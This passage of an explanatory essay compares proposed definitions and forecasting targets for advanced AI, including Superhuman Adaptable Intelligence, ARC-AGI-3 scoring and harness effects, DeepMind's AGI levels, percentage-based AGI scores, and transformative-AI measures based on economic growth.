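Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected to similar arguments from LeCun about human intelligence before the paper came out, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. In a December 2025 post on X, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed with Hassabis.

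Hassabis calls human brains "extremely general" because he thinks that, with enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything computable. This is the sense in which a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, is general. He does not think humans have universal intelligence, which is Legg and Hutter's idea of acting well in every computable environment.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

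Hassabis' standard is too easy to meet, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any program, and few people would call it generally intelligent. The paper's standard is too hard, because no finite system could handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides accept that people can learn an unusually wide range of tasks in one lifetime. They disagree about whether to call this "general", and settling that would not change the date in any forecast.

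The definition of SAI does not say whether the humans compared with the AI may use tools, and this matters for forecasts. In the chess example, humans lose to programs that humans wrote. If people may use those programs, they can already play as well as the best computer, and it would be much harder for an AI to exceed them.

### Which tasks, and how fast?

The paper defines SAI in two ways. According to the abstract, SAI can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". According to the formal definition, it can adapt to exceed them at "any task humans can do". An AI that could learn to outperform people in every profession but could never learn to juggle would probably be SAI under the abstract's definition but not under the formal one. An AI that can learn every human task can also learn the important ones, so the formal definition cannot be met before the abstract's.

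For tasks that humans can't do, the formal definition requires "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible measures, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. The choice matters to a forecaster, though, because it can change which tasks count. Identifying a missing person by smell, as a dog can, would be useful to the police but earns very little money, so it might count under social agreement but not under economic value.

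The metric for SAI is how fast a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues think this makes SAI easier to assess than a definition based on doing tasks, which needs an endless list of tests. But a tester measuring learning speed also has to choose what the system should learn. An AI might learn card games in minutes and plumbing in months, so its speed on one is weak evidence of its speed on the other.

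The idea is close to one François Chollet proposed in 2019, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system knows before it starts), experience (the practice or data it gets while learning) and generalization difficulty (how much the final test differs from what it has already seen). A system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with fewer priors and less experience, or if it can handle a test that differs more from what it has seen.

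Suppose two programs reach the same level at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. Chollet would consider the first more intelligent, unless its developers had built in the winning strategy. But if the second program played its games in a ten-minute simulation and the first took two hours, the second learned faster and would do better on the SAI metric. Goldfeder and colleagues don't object to this kind of practice, and mention large-scale simulation as a way to surpass people. The two measures give more similar results for tasks such as nursing, where much of the practice has to happen in real time.

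Chollet also wants to compare machines with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the ARC-AGI tests, uses a definition based on his. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it requires AGI to be able to learn every skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the reference point, but "exceed humans" still requires a comparison with human performance.

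An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other, so either target could be reached first. SAI must become better than humans but has no deadline, so an AI that needed 30 years of practice to surpass radiologists could still qualify. The ARC Prize definition requires an AI to learn as efficiently as people but only to become as good as they are.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, measures how much human help a system needs. Engineers who train a model have to choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. Kriuk estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such decisions. A system has Artificial Adaptive Intelligence to the extent that it performs competitively on a wide variety of tasks without "human-specified tunable hyperparameters".

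Kriuk means this as a stage on the way to AGI, not a replacement for it. He describes four stages: narrow systems have many settings, automated systems tune them with methods that have settings of their own, adaptive systems have none, and general systems also form their own goals. He thinks larger models have made great progress in covering many tasks but almost none in changing their own structure. For example, a large language model keeps the same structure even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem.

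Kriuk says that no system without such settings exists yet, and he considers the definition falsifiable because anyone can count them. But the count depends on what qualifies as a setting and who chooses it. Kriuk includes the wording of a prompt, so every user who rephrases a question is choosing a setting. If another AI chose the settings, the human count would fall to zero even though the model had not changed. The definition also ignores speed. It ranks a system that learns a task alone in a year above one that learns it in an hour after an engineer has adjusted forty settings, while the SAI metric ranks them the other way round.

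### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a practical test of learning, in March 2026. It consists of short computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so they require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can block each other. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed it on their first encounter.

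The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a human baseline:

Level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. The test therefore measures experience, as Chollet's definition does, rather than time or computing cost.

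At launch, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

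OpenAI had reported in July that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the features turned on.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) states one interpretation of the September results in its title. The 37-point gap does come from the harness, since the model is the same, but the harness's features are not instructions for playing the games, and developers can turn them on for other work. Testing a model without them is like testing a person's ability to learn while erasing their memory after every move and leaving them only a notepad. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a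 customer could get the system to learn.

*ARC-AGI-3* stated in April that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, because a future AGI should not need special help with new tasks. ARC Prize was mainly worried about harnesses that people had designed for its games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. In September, ARC Prize said it would report both Standard and Provider Adapter results from then on. If a forecaster had been asked in April whether a model would reach 90% on the leaderboard by the end of 2026, the answer would now depend on which of the two results counts.

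With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. Even so, it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He is impressed that it builds symbolic models of the games, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how it works.

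Testers also can't easily tell how much a model had learned before the test. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle from an earlier version of ARC, the model used the correct ARC color code, though the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. To reduce this problem, it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. In Chollet's terms, testers need to know a system's priors to calculate its efficiency, but AI companies rarely publish their training data.

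The score also leaves out cost, which ARC Prize reports separately. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports its results in law, coding and office work, but not on ARC-AGI-3. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test from the same month that does measure learning. The company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before doing the task in unfamiliar surroundings. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 46, but none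 of the models put any laundry into the washing machine.

GPT-6 Astra can learn a new puzzle game with fewer actions than most people, but five practice runs were not enough for it to learn to load a washing machine. AI's learning ability appears to be as uneven as its other abilities. The software around the model also matters. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better controls raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, with no change to the model.

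### Writing a forecasting question for SAI

Suppose a forecasting website wants to ask when SAI will arrive. It could simply copy the formal definition and ask whether such an AI will exist by the end of 2035. Nobody could ever confirm a "yes", because that would mean testing every task humans can do. The website needs a sample of tasks, and might try this:

> By the end of 2035, will an AI system outperform the median of ten experienced workers on at least 90 of 100 tasks, after no more than 30 days of practice on each? A panel will draw the tasks at random from a public list of occupations after the developer submits the system.

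Drawing the tasks late prevents the developer from preparing the system for them. But a list of occupations leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, and everything that humans can't do. For the second half of the definition, the website would need another list, perhaps starting with predicting protein structures, and someone would have to decide which tasks are useful enough to include. That list would have no human results to beat, so it would need a different passing mark.

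The 30-day limit is also unclear, because a developer could run 1,000 copies of the system and combine what they learn, giving it about 82 years of practice in a month. The website could instead limit the total practice across all copies, which would be closer to Chollet's definition. It would also have to specify whether engineers may adjust the system for each task.

Even with all this settled, the result depends heavily on the learning budget, the human baseline and the threshold. Imagine that the panel tests a system in 2035 and gets these results:

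| Practice per task | Tasks on which it beats the median worker | Tasks on which it beats the best human |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 74 | 31 |
| 30 days | 93 | 58 |
| One year | 97 | 85 |

The answer to the website's question is "yes", because the system beat the median worker on 93 tasks after 30 days. If the question had allowed only one day of practice, or had required the system to beat the best human, the answer would have been "no". If the threshold had been 80 tasks, the answer would have been "yes" even against the best human, as long as the system had a year to practice.

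Goldfeder and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which of these six results to use. "Exceed humans" suggests a comparison with the best human, and the absence of a deadline suggests allowing the longest practice, which gives a result of 85 tasks out of 100. The system would then fail the formal definition, because "any task" means all 100. It would pass this part of the test under the abstract's wording if the panel decided that the other 15 tasks were unimportant.

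## Levels and scores that grade AGI instead of replacing it

Goldfeder and colleagues replaced AGI with a different target, but other researchers keep AGI and try to measure how close AI systems are to it. Google DeepMind sorts systems into levels, while Hendrycks and colleagues give each system a percentage, with AGI at 100%. Forecasters can then predict intermediate stages as well as AGI itself, but only if judges can agree on a system's level or score.

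### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew up a grid. The rows are levels of performance compared with people. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly limited set, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

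| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
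| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates Finnish is compared only with people who know Finnish. A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most tasks. A Competent AGI could therefore be superhuman at chess and still be worse than most accountants at accounting. A system doesn't have to be in use to qualify for a level.

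Morris and colleagues place other people's definitions on the same scale. They match Agüera y Arcas' view that language models are already AGI to Emerging AGI. They match Legg's early description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, to Competent AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso AGI. The charter doesn't include a percentile, so placing it at Virtuoso is a judgment.

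A separate scale describes how much people leave to the AI. Its six levels are no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as an agent that acts on its own. Morris and colleagues estimate which capabilities make each arrangement likely to work. They think Emerging AGI is enough for a consultant that summarizes documents on request, but that a fully autonomous agent probably requires Virtuoso AGI. The risks also change, from excessive trust in a consultant to concentration of power with agents. A hospital could have an Expert AGI and use it only as a consultant, so forecasting autonomy partly depends on predicting what people will allow.

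### Where would a current model go?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is at least Emerging AGI, because ChatGPT was already at that level in 2023. It can also arguably learn new skills, since it learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the human baseline. Its failure to load a simulated washing machine doesn't count against it, because the general column covers only non-physical tasks.

Whether Astra has risen above Emerging depends on a number that Morris and colleagues decline to give. They require a level's standard on "most" tasks, but they also expect the share a system must pass to be very high, though probably not 100%. Imagine that a panel tests a model on 100 tasks and gets these results:

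| Standard | Tasks on which the model meets it |
|---|---|
| Unskilled human | 98 |
| 50th percentile of skilled adults | 82 |
| 90th percentile | 57 |
| 99th percentile | 24 |

Given the same data, a judge who requires a model to reach a level on more than half of the tasks would call this model an Expert AGI. One who requires 80% would call it Competent, and one who requires 90% would call it Emerging.

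Judges could also disagree about the comparison group. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should compare it with people who can draw, and many illustrators would do better against it than the average adult. They leave open whether the people in the comparison group may use AI tools, but they prefer to compare a self-driving car with drivers who have modern safety aids.

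Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging AGI, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) correctly reports. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mistakenly reports that Morris and colleagues put current systems at Competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. The mistake is understandable, because the grid lists language models twice, as general systems for their overall performance and as Competent narrow systems for tasks such as writing short essays.

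According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a different objection, that the grid treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and they propose five degrees of generality based on how many and how varied a system's tasks are. This would help with a model that handles all kinds of office work but cannot learn anything new. On the original grid, a judge has to call it either narrow, which seems wrong given its versatility, or general, which ignores the requirement that it be able to learn.

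### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of these disputes by listing the tests. Each of their ten areas is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Area | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in two sciences on exams for US high-school students | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
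| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
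| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many points depend on a fixed threshold. On the shape patterns from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two at the 90th or above. It takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, for up to four points. A system earns another four points only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a set called SimpleQA. Cutting a model's rate from 40% to 6% would be a large improvement but would earn none of those four points.

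The memory tests take place in a new session so that the system can't look back at the earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers often make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that mistaking them for real breadth leads to bad estimates of when AGI will arrive. The tests also forbid external tools such as web search, so a grader must decide whether a feature that saves notes about the user is an external tool or part of the system's memory. Up to 10 points could depend on that decision.

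Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to differ, and invite people to publish their own scores and judge whether other people's are reasonable. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform only when prompted. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gives the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is for a model from 2025, and newer models may score much higher.

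### Should an average or the weakest area decide?

The total is an average, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with no long-term memory would still earn nine points toward AGI for scoring 90% on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this, warning that a system with a 90% total but no ability to store memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

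The following invented systems show how much the method of combining scores matters. The even system scores 70% in every area. The forgetful system scores 80% in seven areas, 70% in two and 0% in long-term memory storage. The last row shows the forgetful system after its developers have raised its memory storage score to 10%.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
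| Even | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Forgetful | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forgetful, with memory at 10% | 71% | 63% | 46% | 10% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so low scores pull the result down even more.

The average doesn't show which system suits a particular customer. Someone who needs a single report translated would probably prefer the forgetful system, because it is better at most things and the job ends before memory matters, while someone who wants an assistant for a year would prefer the even one.

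Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and combines the methods in one formula:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one area, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at −1 the harmonic mean, and for very negative values almost exactly the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The 58% is a point above the current figure from Hendrycks and colleagues.)

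Fourati considers 24% more realistic because GPT-5 solved only about 10% to 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC test. This is weak support because a share of puzzles solved and a share of an educated adult's abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason to expect the numbers to match.

The 24% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, although GPT-5's memory would be no better.

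Many people would fail if their weakest area decided the result. A blind lawyer would lose most of the points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. She can do her job because other abilities and tools make up for her lack of sight, and Fourati's measure penalizes this kind of compensation. Whether an AI can compensate for poor memory in the same way depends on the work. Rereading a long text may be enough for an afternoon's programming, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

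The choice of method doesn't affect the date of AGI under the Hendrycks definition. A system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every area, and then every method in the table gives 100%. The weights don't affect the date either. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10% for each area because they don't know which abilities matter most in machines, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Giving memory 30% and speed 2% would change GPT-5's score but not what a system must do to reach 100%. These choices matter only to people who forecast a lower score, such as 90%, or who use the current score to judge how close AGI is.

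A question about a lower score can avoid the amnesia problem by setting a minimum for each area. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines levels this way, requiring a system's worst result on any set of tests to pass a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory. However, its "AGI" level also requires sustained self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate milestone, so a system could score 100% on their tests without reaching that level.

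### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed way of measuring progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

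Testers would give an AI system a range of private tasks for each faculty and have an independent party check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent, and calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

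The comparison group is very different from the one in the levels framework, although Morris and Legg worked on both. In that framework, Competent AGI must match the median of people who have each skill. The new sample includes many people who have never studied law or medicine, so a system could beat its median on legal knowledge and still know less than most lawyers.

In another respect, the new standard is stricter than it looks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, but still far below half.

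Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept that this can invalidate a test, since a system that looks up a historical event online isn't showing that it remembers the event. At a minimum, they want the human participants to have the same tools.

The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

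### Forecasting a level or a score

The levels let a forecaster give several dates instead of one, such as 2028 for Competent AGI, 2030 for Expert and 2040 for Virtuoso. These dates show that she expects rapid progress up to the level of good professionals and slow progress after that. Under one fixed set of rules, a higher level can't come before a lower one, so readers can also check her forecasts for consistency. But the levels are broad, so a model that improves from the 51st percentile to the 89th on every task remains Competent.

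With a percentage score, a forecaster can predict a number for a given year, and extrapolation seems easy. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 percentage points higher. At the same rate, a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

The scores by area make this date look much less reliable. GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI, and 23 of those points were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it had made no progress over GPT-4. Extending a straight line means assuming that progress in those areas will start. It could also start suddenly, since a good method for storing memories might add up to 10 points at once. Fourati's measure, the geometric mean, would rise even more sharply. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to more than 50%.

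Tests can also become too easy. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the open problem that OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving would not raise the score. The score therefore misses a growing part of what AI can do, though this isn't a fault in a test of whether an AI matches an educated adult. A model's training data may also include the answers, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase the questions, while Burnell and colleagues want to keep the tests private.

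Morris and colleagues would keep adding tasks to a test so that it doesn't become outdated. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which also ties AGI to numerical thresholds, lets experts in each field tighten those thresholds over time. Both practices help researchers but cause trouble for forecasters, because the same system might pass in 2027 and fail in 2029. A forecasting question therefore has to specify which version of the test it uses.

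The most basic objection is that all these schemes judge machines by abilities that matter in people. Psychologists value tests like Raven's because people who do well on them tend to do well on other cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI. An AI that controls a computer entirely through code would lose a point for being unable to draw circles with a mouse, and it would gain nothing for abilities people lack, such as perceiving surroundings with laser scanners. A forecaster can accept this if the question is when machines will match human abilities, but predicting when they will replace accountants or speed up drug research would require showing that the score predicts those things. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the faculties in their scheme and real-world performance still needs testing.

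## Transformative AI and other targets based on effects in the world

Forecasters can also address the uncertain link between test scores and real-world performance by making real-world results the target. One such target is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could be a humanlike machine, a program that only does chemistry, or a set of surveillance tools.

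### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI to help the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy choose its priorities. He wanted to know how many people AI might affect and how deeply. He did not require generality because an AI could have enormous effects while lacking many human abilities. For example, a system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do little else.

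Karnofsky put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, some of which did not require copying most of what human brains do. He based the figure mainly on long discussions with three AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Their list of unsolved problems did not look especially long, and some of the problems seemed likely to share a solution.

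The short definition leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. An AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- it can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a revolution
- it can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned over half of the world's wages
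- it is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and itself becomes the main driver of such a revolution

The condition about jobs and wages requires only that an AI be able to do the work, so an AI that nobody was using could meet it. The other two require the revolution to happen. Karnofsky accepts that an AI could meet one definition without meeting the other, though he thinks an AI that met the detailed definition would probably meet the short one too.

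The choice between jobs and wages can also change the date. In a hypothetical world of 100 workers, 30 office workers earn $50,000 each and 70 manual workers earn $10,000 each. An AI that could do all the office work and nothing else would cover 30% of the jobs but 68% of the wages. It would count as transformative under Karnofsky's wording, but a target based only on jobs would not be met until there were capable robots.

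Open Philanthropy later explained that readers often confused TAI with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, a much smaller change than Karnofsky had in mind. To show the difference, it charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

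### Measuring the change by economic growth

Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, two of Karnofsky's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, made the target easier to measure by connecting it to growth in world output. Cotra did this in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, and Davidson in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

The Industrial Revolution raised annual growth from roughly 0.1% to roughly 1%. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

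| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 101 |
| 1% | 70 | 110 |
| 3% | 23 | 134 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. A change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution could mean that growth rises tenfold again, to 30%, or that it rises by another 0.9 percentage points, to 3.9%. At 3.9%, output would double in 18 years instead of 23, which many people would hardly notice. Cotra and Davidson both chose the much more demanding tenfold increase.

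Cotra called AI transformative if it would raise economic growth about tenfold, provided that people used it wherever it was profitable. She estimated when someone could afford to train such a system. Her "biological anchors" are guesses, based on biology, at how much computation the training would require. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation in the evolution of animal brains, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between and combined them with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median year was around 2050.

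The result depends heavily on the anchor. For example, if the computation a developer can afford grows tenfold every four years, raising the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations delays the date by 24 years. Cotra defines transformative AI by its economic effects, but her model estimates the year when training it becomes affordable. The model therefore forecasts capability, and the effects could come much later.

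Davidson's target was explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and he asked whether it could happen by 2100. For most of history, he argued, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke in the late 19th century when, as families grew richer, they began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more computers, and the computers can do research. Davidson considered explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

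One reason for doubt is that the work AI can't do may limit total output. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by almost 14. Suppose every product requires a fixed amount of each task, the number of workers stays the same, and they all move to the tasks AI can't do. Output could then grow 14-fold only if AI took over about 93% of the work. In a real economy, people can often replace a scarce task with something else, so the required share would be lower. But an AI that did only half of all work would probably not be enough.

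Growth is also an incomplete measure of transformation. A government that used AI to watch every citizen could change the world permanently without raising output. Karnofsky's definition covers this possibility, but Davidson's does not.

### Degrees of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "transformative AI" to "AGI" but think people use it too loosely. They found four definitions of transformative AI, one of which covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. They propose three levels, all of which require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available.

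Narrowly transformative AI changes one part of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain transformative AI affects most important parts of life, as electricity did. One sign of it would be higher productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI changes the main measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone model plain "transformative AI" on electricity, which they consider a smaller change than the Industrial Revolution. Only their "radically transformative AI" corresponds to Karnofsky's target. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2032" could therefore refer to either of two very different events. Forecasts labeled "transformative AI" also aren't always about the economy. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, gave forecasts for five scenarios but by design reached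 no conclusion about economic impact.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by an AI's potential to cause the change, because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. This lets people classify a system before its effects appear, but it also makes the classification hard to disprove, since a supporter can always reply that an AI with disappointing results still has the potential. They thought that wider use of surveillance technology that already existed might be enough to reach the lowest level, so there may be nothing left to forecast at that level.

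### Automated science and a money-making test

In 2021 Karnofsky suggested a more specific target, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is AI that can do essentially everything humans do to advance science and technology. It is narrower than AGI, because it doesn't have to teach children or argue a case in court. It must advance fields such as medicine and energy, so it is broader than AI that automates only AI research. Unlike TAI, PASTA is defined by its abilities, so it could exist before it had changed anything.

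Karnofsky chose this ability because faster science could drive the kind of growth that Davidson described. How much AI would speed up science is uncertain. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for design and six for trials on patients. An AI that finished the design in two weeks would shorten the project only to about six years. It could work on thousands of drugs at once, but later projects often depend on the results of earlier ones. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on doing research in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research and development.

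Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a target that people could test sooner. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he described "artificial capable intelligence", meaning AI that can achieve complex goals with little supervision. His test is to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find a product, arrange for a factory to make it, advertise it and deal with customers.

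Requiring an AI to make a $900,000 profit tests whether it can act in the world, which an exam doesn't. But profit also depends on luck and competitors. If an AI has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and its developer makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A forecasting question would therefore have to limit the number of attempts and require the developer to report the failures. Competition matters because if a market offers a total profit of $9 million, at most ten copies of the AI can make $900,000 each, however capable the rest are. Passing would also be weak evidence of an effect on the wider economy, because an AI could pass by running one successful online shop.

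### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver takes the opposite approach in his book *On the Edge* and ranks technologies only by their impact. His Technological Richter Scale has ten levels, each with about ten times the impact of the one below. Zvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes the description of each level. Credit cards are at level 7, among the leading inventions of a decade. Electricity and the internet are at level 8, as candidates for technology of the century. Level 9 is for inventions that changed the course of history, such as fire and the printing press. A level 10 technology begins a new epoch for the planet, as AI would if it took over humanity's dominant position.

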